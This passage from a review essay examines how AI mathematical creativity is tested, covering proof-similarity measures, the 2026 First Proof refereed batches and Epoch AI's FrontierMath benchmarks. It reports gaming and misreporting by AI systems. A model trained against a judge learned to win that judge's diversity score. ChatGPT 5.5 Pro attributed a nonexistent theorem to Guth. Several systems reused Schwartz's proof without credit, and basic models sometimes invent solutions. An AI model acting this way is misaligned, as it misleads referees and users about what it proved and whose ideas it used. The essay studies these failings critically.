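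Comparing the raw text of the formal proofs didn't distinguish a rewrite of a proof from a different proof. Euclid's proof had a similarity of 0.51 to one of its own rewrites, 0.50 to Goldbach's proof and 0.51 to Furstenberg's. A Jaccard comparison of everything each proof depends on did much better. It gave 1.00, 0.43 and 0.33 for the same three pairs, which is the order a mathematician would expect.

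Nikolaou also ran the proofs as programs that take a finite list of primes and return one that is missing. Given 2, 3, 5 and 7, Goldbach's proof returns 17, while Euclid's and Furstenberg's both return 211. Euclid's and Furstenberg's agreed on all 1,024 lists tested, so by this measure Furstenberg's topological proof is the same as Euclid's. But a small change to how one step of Furstenberg's proof picks a number makes the agreement disappear.

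Informal solutions have the same problem. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that, on common similarity measures, a reworded solution could score as less similar to the original than a solution that used a different method. People did better, but two annotators agreed on only 80 per cent of pairs about whether the approach was the same.

### From different to creative

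All these tests rely in some way on a different solution being a sign of creativity. The Euclid study shows how weak a sign it can be. Proposition 18 of Book V says that if a is to b as c is to d, then a + b is to b as c + d is to d. Heath's proof argues by contradiction from three earlier theorems, while the AI proof checks the definition of proportion directly. The lists of what the two proofs use have nothing in common, so their similarity is zero, the lowest possible. But checking the definition is one of the most obvious things for a mathematician to try. GPT-6 Astra had 161 proofs in category D and Fable 5.1 had 34, but this is not good evidence that Astra is almost five times as creative.

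A different proof can also be a worse one. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared Lean proofs written by OpenAI's systems with human-written proofs from mathlib, the main library of Lean mathematics. One measure was how much shorter each proof could be if every repeated piece were proved once and reused. The AI proofs had achieved 31 per cent of the possible saving and the human ones 73 per cent, which means the AI proofs were much more redundant.

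A model may also pass by recalling a second known proof when it is shown the first. The solutions in CreativeMath are on a public website, so the model may have read the ones that the testers held back. Checking its answer against the full list of posted solutions catches some of these cases, but not a proof that the model remembers from a textbook. Recalling a second proof and knowing when it applies are useful, but neither requires the model to find an approach that experts would miss.

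A model used as a judge has often learned from much the same text as the model that solves the problems, so it may miss the same errors and favour the same kinds of solution. Lee and colleagues found that a solver can also learn to produce solutions that its particular judge scores highly. They trained a small model with a reward for solutions that a judge model considered distinct. During training, the number of approaches in 16 correct solutions fell by 18 per cent according to that judge and by 38 per cent according to an independent one. By the independent judge's count, it ended up lower than after ordinary training with no reward for variety. A company that optimised for a score like CreativeMath's could get the same result without noticing.

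The best reply is that difference is easy to measure and to compare across systems. Computing a Jaccard score requires no judgment of beauty or depth, and anyone with the same citation lists will get the same number. Expert panels are slow and expensive, and their members disagree. Difference is also part of creativity. A system that cannot depart from the solution it is given, even when asked, is missing something, so a low score for difference is informative even if a high one is not. Variety is useful in practice too. Lee and colleagues found that a model given several attempts at a problem does better if the attempts use different approaches.

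This is a good defence of the tests as a first filter, but a weaker one of rankings, because scores are comparable only if the known solutions, the judges and the instructions stay fixed. Hou and colleagues point out that any claim of novelty is open to the question "novel compared to what?", and that newer models may have an advantage because they were trained on more of the existing solutions.

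### What a human control group would add

None of these studies gave people the same task as the AI under the same conditions. In the Euclid study, the human proofs all come from one book. If several mathematicians re-proved the propositions from the same list of permitted citations, their similarity to each other would provide a baseline for the 0.37 figure. An average of about 0.37 would mean that Heath is no further from the AI than from another mathematician, while an average of 0.68 would make the case for a distinct AI style much stronger.

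A control group would show how many alternative solutions the CreativeMath problems have. If forty strong competitors see a problem's standard solution and none can produce another, a model's failure to do so is weak evidence that it lacks creativity.

The group would also show how obvious a solution is, which the current tests don't measure. Suppose thirty of the forty people suggest using remainders for 13⁴ − 11⁴ within a few minutes. A model that does the same has found a different solution but not a creative one. If only one of the forty thinks of an approach and it works, a model that finds it has a better claim to creativity. The testers would have to mix the human and AI solutions and hide who wrote them, so that the judges could not raise or lower a proof's mark because a machine wrote it.

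## First Proof, the refereed test on unpublished problems

First Proof tests whether AI systems can prove results that mathematicians have proved but not yet published. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University and ten other mathematicians started it, and it ran three times in 2026, with ten new problems each time. The first round was an open experiment with no marking. In the second and third, the organisers ran every system themselves and about thirty specialists refereed the proofs, much as they would for a journal.

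### February: an open experiment

Abouzaid and colleagues released the problems on 5 February and their own solutions on 13 February. Most of the problems were lemmas, smaller results that a longer paper needs along the way, and each had a proof of about five pages or less. The organisers capped the length because of the technical limitations of the AI systems then available. Anyone could try any system, and nobody checked how much people had helped the systems. The organisers declined to call the set a benchmark because it was small and had no marking scheme.

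OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems and judged that at least five of its proofs (for Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) were probably correct (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). It had also believed the proof for Problem 2, but changed its view after the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. The model was still in training, and later versions solved problems that earlier ones had not. Staff sometimes suggested retrying a strategy that had looked promising, asked for more detail after experts had read a proof, and for some problems picked the best of a few attempts.

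Google DeepMind kept people out of the proof-writing. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) describe pasting the problems unaltered into two versions of Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on the Gemini model. Both versions gave proofs for the same six problems (2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10) and returned nothing for the other four. The experts DeepMind consulted accepted four proofs from one version and five from the other, or six counting the better proof of each problem. On Problem 8, only five of seven experts called the better proof correct. The experts agreed about the mathematics but not about whether a sketchy step needed more than minor revisions.

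The totals of five and six don't show which company had the better system. Each relied on its own experts, and selection alone can make a large difference. If a model proves a given lemma one time in three, having an expert pick out any correct proof from four attempts raises the success rate from 33 to 80 per cent. Feng and colleagues call this a potentially huge advantage that has little to do with AI capability, and they admit using their own expertise to choose between Aletheia's two versions. OpenAI's suggestions are a bigger problem for measuring creativity, because recognising a promising strategy is part of the creative work.

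Problem 7 gives a hint about endurance. It had appeared as an open problem in a 2023 book, and Aletheia used about ten times as much computation on it as the team had seen before, much of it to get a proof past its own checker. One version of Aletheia produced a correct proof and the other a critically flawed one, so long effort and checking did not always lead to a correct proof.

### June: a controlled test

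In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) describe a much stricter design. They asked mathematicians for problems that needed a nonstandard insight and had an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. In advance, each contributor also filed a statement of what was new in the proof, how it worked and how hard the problem was. Another expert refereed the human proof.

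The contributors then tried their problems on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to weed out any that a standard method or a closely related paper would settle. They used a service that kept no record of the queries and allowed thirty minutes per attempt. Two candidates were dropped because their answers followed quickly from published results. The models solved none of the ten problems in the final set. Gilbert, one of the contributors, recalls in *First Proof, Second Proof* that there were about twenty candidates and that people reworded their questions to get the most out of the models.

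Between 28 May and 1 June, the organisers ran four systems on their own cloud account. Each system received all ten problems and had 24 hours, with no spending cap and no further human input. Only publicly available models could take part, which ruled out Aletheia. OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt, and three university teams entered harnesses. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, and the Moonshot Harness, from UCLA, relied mainly on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

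Thirty referees met at Harvard for two days to mark the proofs. Each solution carried a random animal name, such as Ocelot or Badger, and two or three referees read it. They could call it essentially flawless, ask for minor or major revisions, or reject it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Revisions to fix an error were minor if the referee thought a specialist could fix it so reliably that nobody would need to check the repair. Correct, comprehensible mathematics received at least the minor revisions grade, however bad the writing or the citations.

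The organisers describe the refereeing as double-blind, but the animal names hid only which system had written a proof. One referee mentioned "another, similar, AI solution" in a report, so that referee knew an AI had written the proof.

ProofCouncil returned nothing on Problem 6 because of a technical fault, which left 39 solutions. Seventeen passed, covering seven of the ten problems.

| System (June 2026) | Problems passed | Total | Cost |
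|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 1, 2, 6, 7, 9 | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | 7 | 1 | about $1,014 |

Momus may have deserved better, since its team found signs that timeouts had corrupted parts of the run.

### Problem 5: a new route

Problem 5 concerns an equation for the temperature along a rod. Random noise disturbs the rod everywhere, and wherever the temperature is exactly zero the rod also gets an infinitely sharp push. The question is whether the system can have more than one invariant measure, a probability distribution that doesn't change over time. Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti took four to five weeks to prove that it can't.

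In their advance statement, the three mathematicians explain that the classical methods fail because the push is too irregular. One of those methods uses Girsanov's theorem, which compares a random process with and without an extra push. They instead adapted newer techniques, which show that solutions with different starting points behave alike in the long run.

ProofCouncil went back to Girsanov's theorem and used it in another way, to compare the equation with a simpler one that has no push and whose invariant measure is a known Gaussian distribution. The comparison required a bound on the total effect of the push. ProofCouncil obtained it with the stochastic sewing lemma, which combines estimates over many short periods into one over a long period. Girsanov's theorem then implies that any set of outcomes with probability zero under the Gaussian distribution also has probability zero for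 the original equation at every later time. A classical argument finishes the proof. The human authors had also used the sewing lemma, but differently, and their intermediate result was somewhat weaker. All three referees rated ProofCouncil's solution essentially flawless.

This approach is good evidence of creativity because it worked and three experts who knew the related methods had tried something different. It isn't a new idea in the strict sense, since the sewing lemma and the other tools were already in the literature.

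However, persistence can also lead to an unusual route. In Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, Abouzaid recalled that on one problem an AI system completed a strategy that the human authors had identified but found too tedious to pursue.

### Problem 2: an old proof in new terms

A Möbius band is a strip of paper given a half twist and joined at the ends. If the strip is one unit wide, it must be more than √3 units long to make a smooth band without stretching or passing through itself. Richard Schwartz of Brown University published a proof of this in 2025, nearly fifty years after two other mathematicians conjectured it. His central insight was that every such band contains two straight segments that are perpendicular, lie in the same plane and do not cross.

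For First Proof, Schwartz replaced the paper strip with a strip of triangles. When the strip is mapped into space, each triangle's edge on the boundary has to shrink while its other two edges grow. The limit is still √3, but the theorem about paper no longer applies directly. An AI system would have to find its own proof or recognise that the published one was relevant and adapt it to the triangles. Schwartz wrote in advance that a correct proof unlike his own would leave him "wildly impressed".

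Three systems passed, all by translating his proof. ProofCouncil followed the paper line by line in places, even using the same labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. The UCLA solution did not cite the paper either, although it cited older work on the subject. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited the paper only as background for the second half of its argument, although the first half was the part that depended on the paper.

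Mathematicians often recognise that a proof carries over to another setting, and this is a useful ability, but here it required less creativity than the original problem did. Schwartz expected a good graduate student who knew his paper to manage it fairly quickly, whereas he had spent about four years, on and off, finding the proof. The second half of ProofCouncil's solution was more original and included a construction from six triangles that surprised the referees.

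The missing citations also make creativity harder to measure. A referee who had never read Schwartz's paper could have credited the machine with his idea. Specialist referees reduce that risk, but only if they know the relevant paper. On Problem 1, referees suspected that two solutions had drawn on uncited work by Dan Turetsky, but could not tell whether the systems had used it or reached similar arguments independently.

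### Problem 4: the missing step

Larry Guth of MIT contributed a problem about four-dimensional boxes. Suppose a map wraps one box over another without increasing the area of any surface inside the first. The task was to prove that if the first box is thin enough in one direction, the side lengths of the two boxes must satisfy at least one of two inequalities. Guth's new step was to remove a rectangle from the second box, remove everything that maps to it from the first, and study the remainders, because they have extra topological structure. He found the proof as a postdoc in about two weeks, spending a third of his working time on it.

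All four systems failed. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was practically the statement it had to prove, attributing it to an earlier paper by Guth that contains no such theorem. The UCLA harness proved a weaker result that follows from standard facts, and Momus began with two false inequalities. ProofCouncil, whose attempt cost $951, got further than the existing literature but stated that its proof was incomplete. One referee recognised some of Guth's ideas in it, "but not the most novel idea in the solution".

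Most failures on a hard problem are difficult to diagnose. This failure shows a fairly clear lack of creativity, because Guth had recorded the new step in advance and the best attempt lacked exactly that step.

A longer search may have made up for it since. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ansatz, a later UCLA harness, solved Problem 4 after two sessions and 281 million tokens, without web access. A language model, not a referee, judged the proof, and Guth's own solution was already public.

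### Judging novelty

In June the referees commented on whether each solution contained new ideas or only standard techniques. Correctness had the most weight, and novelty had no separate mark.

Problem 3 shows why a single mark would be awkward. It concerns a weighted vote in which each person independently votes yes with probability p, and the weights add up to 1. The problem is to find the values of p for which the total weight of the yes votes is at least p with probability at least p. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov noticed a connection with the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture about sums of numbers. They then used a published theorem about that conjecture to show that the bound holds for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

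ProofCouncil proved the inequality for p = 1/k, where k is any positive whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The referees passed the solution and called its mathematics genuinely novel. But its main tool was, after rescaling, a case of the conjecture that the human authors had used. ProofCouncil did not make this connection, which the authors considered their most important observation.

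The October test gave separate marks for correctness, exposition and attribution, according to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). It had no score for novelty. The attribution score can expose borrowed ideas, but a fully referenced proof may still be routine.

### October: negative marking and higher scores

The third batch allowed human proofs of up to twelve pages. Five systems took the test between 2 and 5 October, again with 24 hours and no human help. Referees gave each solution a score from −1 to 1, and an average of at least 0.5 for correctness counted as correct. A system that submitted nothing scored zero. Jiang and colleagues list the results:

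| System (October 2026) | Main base model | Correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no harness | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 |

Under negative marking, a system scores higher if it recognises when it has no proof. If a right solution earns one point and a wrong one loses one, submitting raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above half. Siege held back on five problems and got three of its five submissions right, or 60 per cent. Astra submitted all ten and got seven right, or 70 per cent. They therefore differ much less in accuracy on submissions than in the number of problems solved. Siege also had no web search, unlike Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean.

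First Proof (2026) reported that Astra's run cost $36 and ProofCouncil's $1,888. The open-weight system, whose model anyone can download, cost about $2,000, and all its submissions contained major errors. Citations were better than in June but still weak. Referees found them adequate in four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average score for exposition.

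### What a harness adds

ProofCouncil cost 52 times as much as Astra alone and solved two more problems. It solved three that Astra missed, on flow entropy, Tyurin mirrors and Darcy minimax, but missed one on geodesic boundaries that Astra solved. No other system solved the flow entropy or Tyurin mirrors problems. MerLean, also built largely on Astra, solved three fewer problems than Astra alone, so a harness can make a model perform worse.

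A good harness helps a model partly by giving it endurance. Abouzaid told Scientific American that a basic model will often call a problem too hard or invent a solution, but that it persists when other models check its work and push it to try again. Persistence was not enough in June, however, when the UCLA harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone at 41 times the cost.

Error checking looks more important on Problem 5. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof, but it cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, and closing that gap was the whole difficulty. ProofCouncil used the same base model and proved the missing estimate. The checker's independence may matter too. In one experiment by Jiang and colleagues, models that reviewed their own claims rejected 3 out of 831. A fresh model then checked 206 of the accepted claims and rejected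 20. The 206 were not a random sample, so the true error rate could be higher or lower.

It is harder to say whether harnesses add ideas. ProofCouncil could consult Claude and Gemini as well as ChatGPT, and a different model may suggest a different approach. In June, ProofCouncil passed two problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed, Problems 3 and 5, and the referees found novel mathematics in both solutions. This fits the view that a harness helps a model to be creative, but the same model might have found those arguments with more attempts.

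Johannes Schmitt of the ProofCouncil team said in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) that the systems lacked one critical and unexpected idea on some unsolved problems, while on others they had the right approach but could not carry through all the details. Problem 4 fits the first description, and Problem 10, about operator algebras, fits the second. One referee approved of ProofCouncil's approach to Problem 10 but thought an expert would need between two days and a week to fix the write-up.

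Long answers were not always careful. Referees complained repeatedly that the systems explained routine steps at length and rushed through the hard ones. One solution to Problem 9 included a justification of (d−1)−b = d−b−1, while in other solutions the systems dismissed the central difficulty of a problem as "standard arguments".

A fairer test of a harness would give the plain model the same budget, enough for about 52 complete runs of Astra, and an automatic checker to pick the best proofs. If this matched ProofCouncil's score, the harness's benefit would come mainly from making repeated attempts and selecting among them. If ProofCouncil still scored higher, the additional improvement would come from how it divides the work or combines models.

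### The limits of ten short problems

Ten problems are too few for fine comparisons. A score of 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 35 to 93 per cent. Astra's and ProofCouncil's results differed on only four problems in October, and ProofCouncil did better on three of them. If each difference were a coin toss, a split of three to one or more uneven would happen five times in eight.

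Any system given the rules could also infer that a proof existed and was short, which a mathematician facing an open question cannot assume. The page limit restricts what the test can show about endurance, although a short proof may take a long time to find. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy put four to five months of serious effort into the work behind Problem 6, which ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved for $11 with the same general strategy. Yet every system failed on Guth's problem, which had taken him two weeks part-time. The time people spent on a problem was a poor guide to how difficult it would be for AI, as it may have been on FrontierMath.

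Pre-testing makes the scores harder to generalise. Suppose older models can solve half of all suitable lemmas, and a new model solves those plus half of the rest. Its true success rate is 75 per cent, but it will score 50 per cent on a test that excludes every lemma the older models solve. The June screening rejected only two candidates, so the bias may have been small. The screening also deliberately selects problems that resist standard methods, so it is not meant to produce a representative sample.

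Humans had a perfect score by construction, because the organisers accepted only problems that already had a human solution. Each contributor had solved one problem in their own specialty, and nobody gave a mathematician ten problems from ten fields and a day to solve them. The results therefore don't support the headline of Castelvecchi's article, which says that humans outperform AI.

Progress between batches is hard to measure for similar reasons. First Proof reports that OpenAI's model and ProofCouncil each solved two more problems in October than in June. ProofCouncil's figure seems to count Problem 6, which it never answered because of the technical fault; otherwise its gain was three. The October problems allowed longer proofs and came from different fields, and the organisers had changed the marking. Nobody matched the batches for difficulty, and the solutions to each batch become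 public, so its problems cannot be reused as a clean test. Running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on the October problems would have provided a common baseline for comparing the two batches.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of unsolved problems, objects that First Proof has few problems and they may not be hard enough for current systems. The October results support the second point, since each problem was solved by at least one system. The organisers plan another batch for January 2027. They could make it harder by raising the page limit again, but they have no concrete way yet to test whether a system can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

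## Benchmarks of unsolved problems with fixed budgets

Every First Proof problem already had a human proof. AI systems have also solved previously unsolved problems, but most of the evidence comes from announcements, where the people making them choose what to report. Epoch AI has built two benchmarks, FrontierMath: Open Problems and FrontierMath Erdős, from lists of unsolved problems drawn up in advance.

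### What announcements leave out

Tao's essay *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) describes several weaknesses in the public evidence. There is reporting bias, because people announce successes and not failures. They also often leave out the number of attempts, the computing bill, and how much human guidance the system had. It is often unclear how much of the solution was already in the literature. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, adds that hardly anyone runs different models on the same problems, so nobody knows which model is best or when models first became able to prove such results.

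OpenAI's August 2026 announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, shows several of these gaps. OpenAI said the tokens needed to find the solutions cost roughly $2,000. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) read this as the cost per solution, although OpenAI's sentence could equally mean the total. Willison also noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. If each attempt costs $2,000 and one in ten succeeds, each solution costs $20,000 on average.

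Failures were common earlier in the year. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of AI attempts at problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* puts the success rate of those attempts at one to two per cent. In April, Tao described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures" in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Companies can disclose how many problems their systems attempted. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives that number as about 4,000 for the 372 results that OpenAI released in October.

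Contamination is harder to deal with because it comes in degrees. At one extreme, the model reproduces a solution it has read. Towards the other, it combines known results in a way that would count as research if a person did it. Using unsolved problems rules out only the reproduction of known solutions.

### FrontierMath: Open Problems

FrontierMath: Open Problems began in January 2026 as a pilot with 14 problems, and Epoch AI expanded it to 50 in July. Working mathematicians propose problems that have resisted serious attempts. An editorial board of Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik reviews them, and each problem goes into one of Epoch's four tiers. The examples here come from the pilot.

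| Tier | What a solution would mean | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Progress on a question at least ten years old that two or more teams have worked on | Networks that improve a bound in Ramsey theory |
| Solid result | Typical good work for a strong researcher in the area | Certain surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points |
| Major advance | News across a broad field such as number theory | A polynomial whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M₂₃ |
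| Breakthrough | A candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics | A method for telling whether one crossing change can untie a knot |

Contributors to the pilot also guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would have to work full time for an even chance of success. Their answers ranged from one to four weeks at the low end to three to ten years at the high end. Many warned Epoch that these guesses might be no better than noise.

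A program called a verifier checks each answer, so answers must be objects or algorithms, not written proofs. One problem is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a square grid of 1s and −1s, with 668 rows, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. For example, the rows 1, 1 and 1, −1 form a Hadamard matrix of order 2. A computer can compare all 222,778 pairs of rows in moments, but it can't try every way to fill the grid, because the number of ways has more than 134,000 digits.

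A verifier can confirm that a proposed object is correct, but not that no correct object exists. Epoch roughly guesses that 10 to 40 per cent of the problems have no solution a verifier could accept, so a system may fail on a problem because no such solution exists.

The first AI solution, in March 2026, was to a Ramsey problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. Will Brian and Paul Larson posed it as a conjecture in 2019 but could not solve it then or in several later attempts. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* credits Kevin Barreto and Liam Price with getting the solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch then found that models from Google and Anthropic could also solve it at least some of the time.

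In July, after AI had solved the problem, Epoch removed it, having decided in hindsight that it was not notable enough. That may be a fair judgment, but Epoch had graded the problems in advance partly to stop anyone from changing the standards after an AI success.

The number of problems counted as solved by AI depends on how credit is assigned. In August, Epoch provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI, after an Anthropic researcher credited three people and Claude. The day before, it had marked the M₂₃ problem as solved by humans, because one of the solvers thought it practically impossible to separate the human and AI reasoning sharply. In September, it introduced a "human + AI" label for problems that people solved by directing AI and probably would not have solved without it, and applied the label to several problems. Epoch suggests counting these as AI solutions when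 an analysis needs a yes or no. Keeping them separate is better for measuring creativity, since the person directing the work may have supplied the decisive idea.

Epoch also hopes to use the benchmark to watch for new theory. In Epoch's view, even the most impressive AI results up to July 2026 had applied known techniques, and a system that developed new theory from scratch to solve a problem would be a significant step. Nobody can tell in advance which problems need new theory, so mathematicians will have to study each solution afterwards. The format works against this aim because, as Epoch acknowledged when it launched the pilot, problems with checkable answers tend to be concrete and may not require new theory. The answer alone is also poor evidence of new theory, since the same Hadamard matrix could come from a new theory or from a month of computation on a supercomputer.

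The benchmark also doesn't give a success rate for each model. Epoch runs each new model four times on each problem, with a million tokens per run. But it retires problems once somebody solves them, and in June it stopped showing failed attempts on its website. Outsiders can buy access to the verifiers, as OpenAI has done. Buyers must tell Epoch about any success, but Epoch's description of the terms doesn't include a requirement to report failures.

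### FrontierMath Erdős

FrontierMath Erdős is closer to a controlled experiment. Erdős (1913–1996) was famous for posing problems, and Bloom runs a website that lists 1,217 of them, 652 of which were unsolved in August 2026. The problems vary widely, and Bloom had previously criticised their use as a measure of AI progress because many of the ones AI had solved were obscure and needed only small changes to well-known techniques.

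For the benchmark, Bloom picked the 68 conjectures, from 65 Erdős problems, that seemed most interesting and difficult. He acknowledges that the choice is personal. A solution to any of them had to merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that Bloom estimated AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets, collections of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum, so a single insight could conceivably settle several at once.

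The model receives each conjecture as a Lean statement and has to prove either the statement or its negation, so false conjectures are still solvable, unlike many of the impossible cases in Open Problems. A separate program, Comparator, checks that the submission proves exactly the original statement and assumes nothing extra. The model can write and run code, keep notes and delegate work to subagents. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Each model gets one attempt per problem, which ends when it has a verified proof, has spent $300, or has worked for 72 hours.

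Epoch tested five models on the 68 problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none.

One of Astra's two solutions was to problem 126, which concerns how many primes must divide at least one of the sums formed by adding every pair from n different whole numbers. For example, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 have the sums 3, 4 and 5, which give the primes 2, 3 and 5. Erdős and Paul Turán proved in 1934 that there are always at least about log n such primes, and Erdős later asked whether the number of primes must grow faster than log n. Astra proved that it must, and its strongest proof gives at least about √n. For a million numbers, log n is about 14 and √n is 1,000, although both bounds also involve a constant factor.

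The other, problem 74, is about infinite networks that are almost bipartite. A network is bipartite if its points can be given two colours so that no link joins two points of the same colour. Here, any n points and the links among them can be made bipartite by removing at most f(n) links, where f grows without limit. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that, however slowly f grows, some such network needs infinitely many colours. Astra disproved this by showing that three colours are enough if f grows slowly enough.

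OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch metered the run at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. The attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually cost between $545 and $572. Epoch later corrected for this and excluded a third solution, to problem 1, because it had cost $405. The correction is imperfect because Astra had paced its work using a meter that overstated its remaining budget.

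### What two out of 68 can show

The score is imprecise because there are so few successes. Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95 per cent interval of about 1 to 10 per cent for 2 out of 68. A score of 0 out of 68 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5 per cent, so the ranges for Astra and the other models overlap. If Astra and Fable 5.1 were equally good, and exactly two problems were solved by only one of them, there would be a one in four chance that Astra solved both.

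These intervals are calculated as if the problems were a random sample, but Bloom chose them. At best, the intervals describe how a model might do on another list that Bloom chose in the same way.

The percentage also means little unless readers know how difficult the problems are. George Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a proof-search system on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and settled nine, or 2.5 per cent. That rate is close to Astra's, but their list contained whatever volunteers had formalized, including fragments and variants of problems.

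### Trying again

Epoch also made further attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets and different agent settings. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five of the 68 problems:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
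| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in every repeat, so its two original successes were not luck. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom thought that the six disproofs of problem 74 used three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also used three.

They also show how a single attempt can understate what a system can do. If Astra's true chance on problem 548 is one in three, a single attempt will usually miss a solution that five attempts would find 87 per cent of the time. The success rates in the table add up to an average of 3.2 problems solved per round of single attempts, though Astra has shown it can solve five. The average measures Astra's reliability, while the total measures how many problems it can solve given repeated attempts. A mathematician with one important problem and plenty of money would care more about the total.

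Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, is a good example of what a single attempt can miss. The conjecture is that a network with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 links contains every tree with k points, where a tree is a connected network without loops. This is easy to prove for k = 3, because if there are more than n/2 links, two of them must share a point. The general case had gone unproved for over sixty years.

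Astra's proof is a short counting argument. For a network with n points and m links, it counts the ways to list the points in some order, v₁ to vₙ, and then choose a later point vⱼ that is linked to v₁. There are exactly 2m(n − 1)! ways. By induction, there are at most (k − 2)n! ways if the network does not contain the tree. So 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, which simplifies to m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A network with more links than that must therefore contain the tree.

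Bloom and Adamczewski call the proof surprisingly short and elegant. Finding such a simple approach after experts had missed it for decades is strong evidence of creativity, but Astra found it in only one of three attempts, at a cost of more than $300. The problem counted as a failure in the official run.

Epoch made 172 attempts on 56 of the problems that Astra never solved, with two to five attempts per problem. If Astra's average chance of success on those attempts were much above 2 per cent, 172 failures in a row would be very unlikely. Astra might still be able to solve a few of these problems, because if it had a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would fail three times in a row 30 per cent of the time. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, and the extra ones solved only two problems, 548 and 571, that the official run had not solved even above its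 price limit. At the $300 limit, the official run cost about $10,000 per solution.

According to *FrontierMath Erdős*, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, and many of the solutions appeared in OpenAI's October release. At least twelve of the problems that Astra failed in all of Epoch's attempts were therefore solvable within two months. But the 17 solutions came from different systems, with unknown budgets and an unknown number of failures, so the count cannot replace the controlled score. The published solutions may also enter the training data of future models, so Epoch plans to compare those models only on problems that were unsolved when their training data ended.

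### Discovery or formalization?

A model can find a correct argument and still score zero on a problem because it cannot formalize it in Lean before the money runs out. The score therefore depends on both finding proofs and formalizing them. If one system finds proofs for 10 per cent of the problems and formalizes three in ten of them, while another finds proofs for 4 per cent and formalizes three in four, both score 3 per cent, even though the first is much better at finding proofs.

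Formalising a proof in Lean can take far more work than writing it in prose. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that was missing from the Lean library. Proofs that use advanced theory need the most extra work. An elementary argument like the one for problem 548 needs little other mathematics formalised first, so the benchmark probably favours short, self-contained ideas over long arguments that rest on a large body of earlier work.

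Current models are much better at formalizing known mathematics than at solving these problems. Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Proves a 20-Year-Old Maths Theorem in 94 Minutes*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 49 of 56 research-level formalization tasks and Claude Fable 5.2 completed 48. This suggests that discovery is the main obstacle for the newest models. The comparison is rough, however, because the formalization test had no $300 limit covering both finding and formalizing a proof. The task that separated the two models, a theorem Agata Smoktunowicz published in 2006, also shows how formalization and discovery overlap, since Astra had to devise its own route around three results missing from the library.

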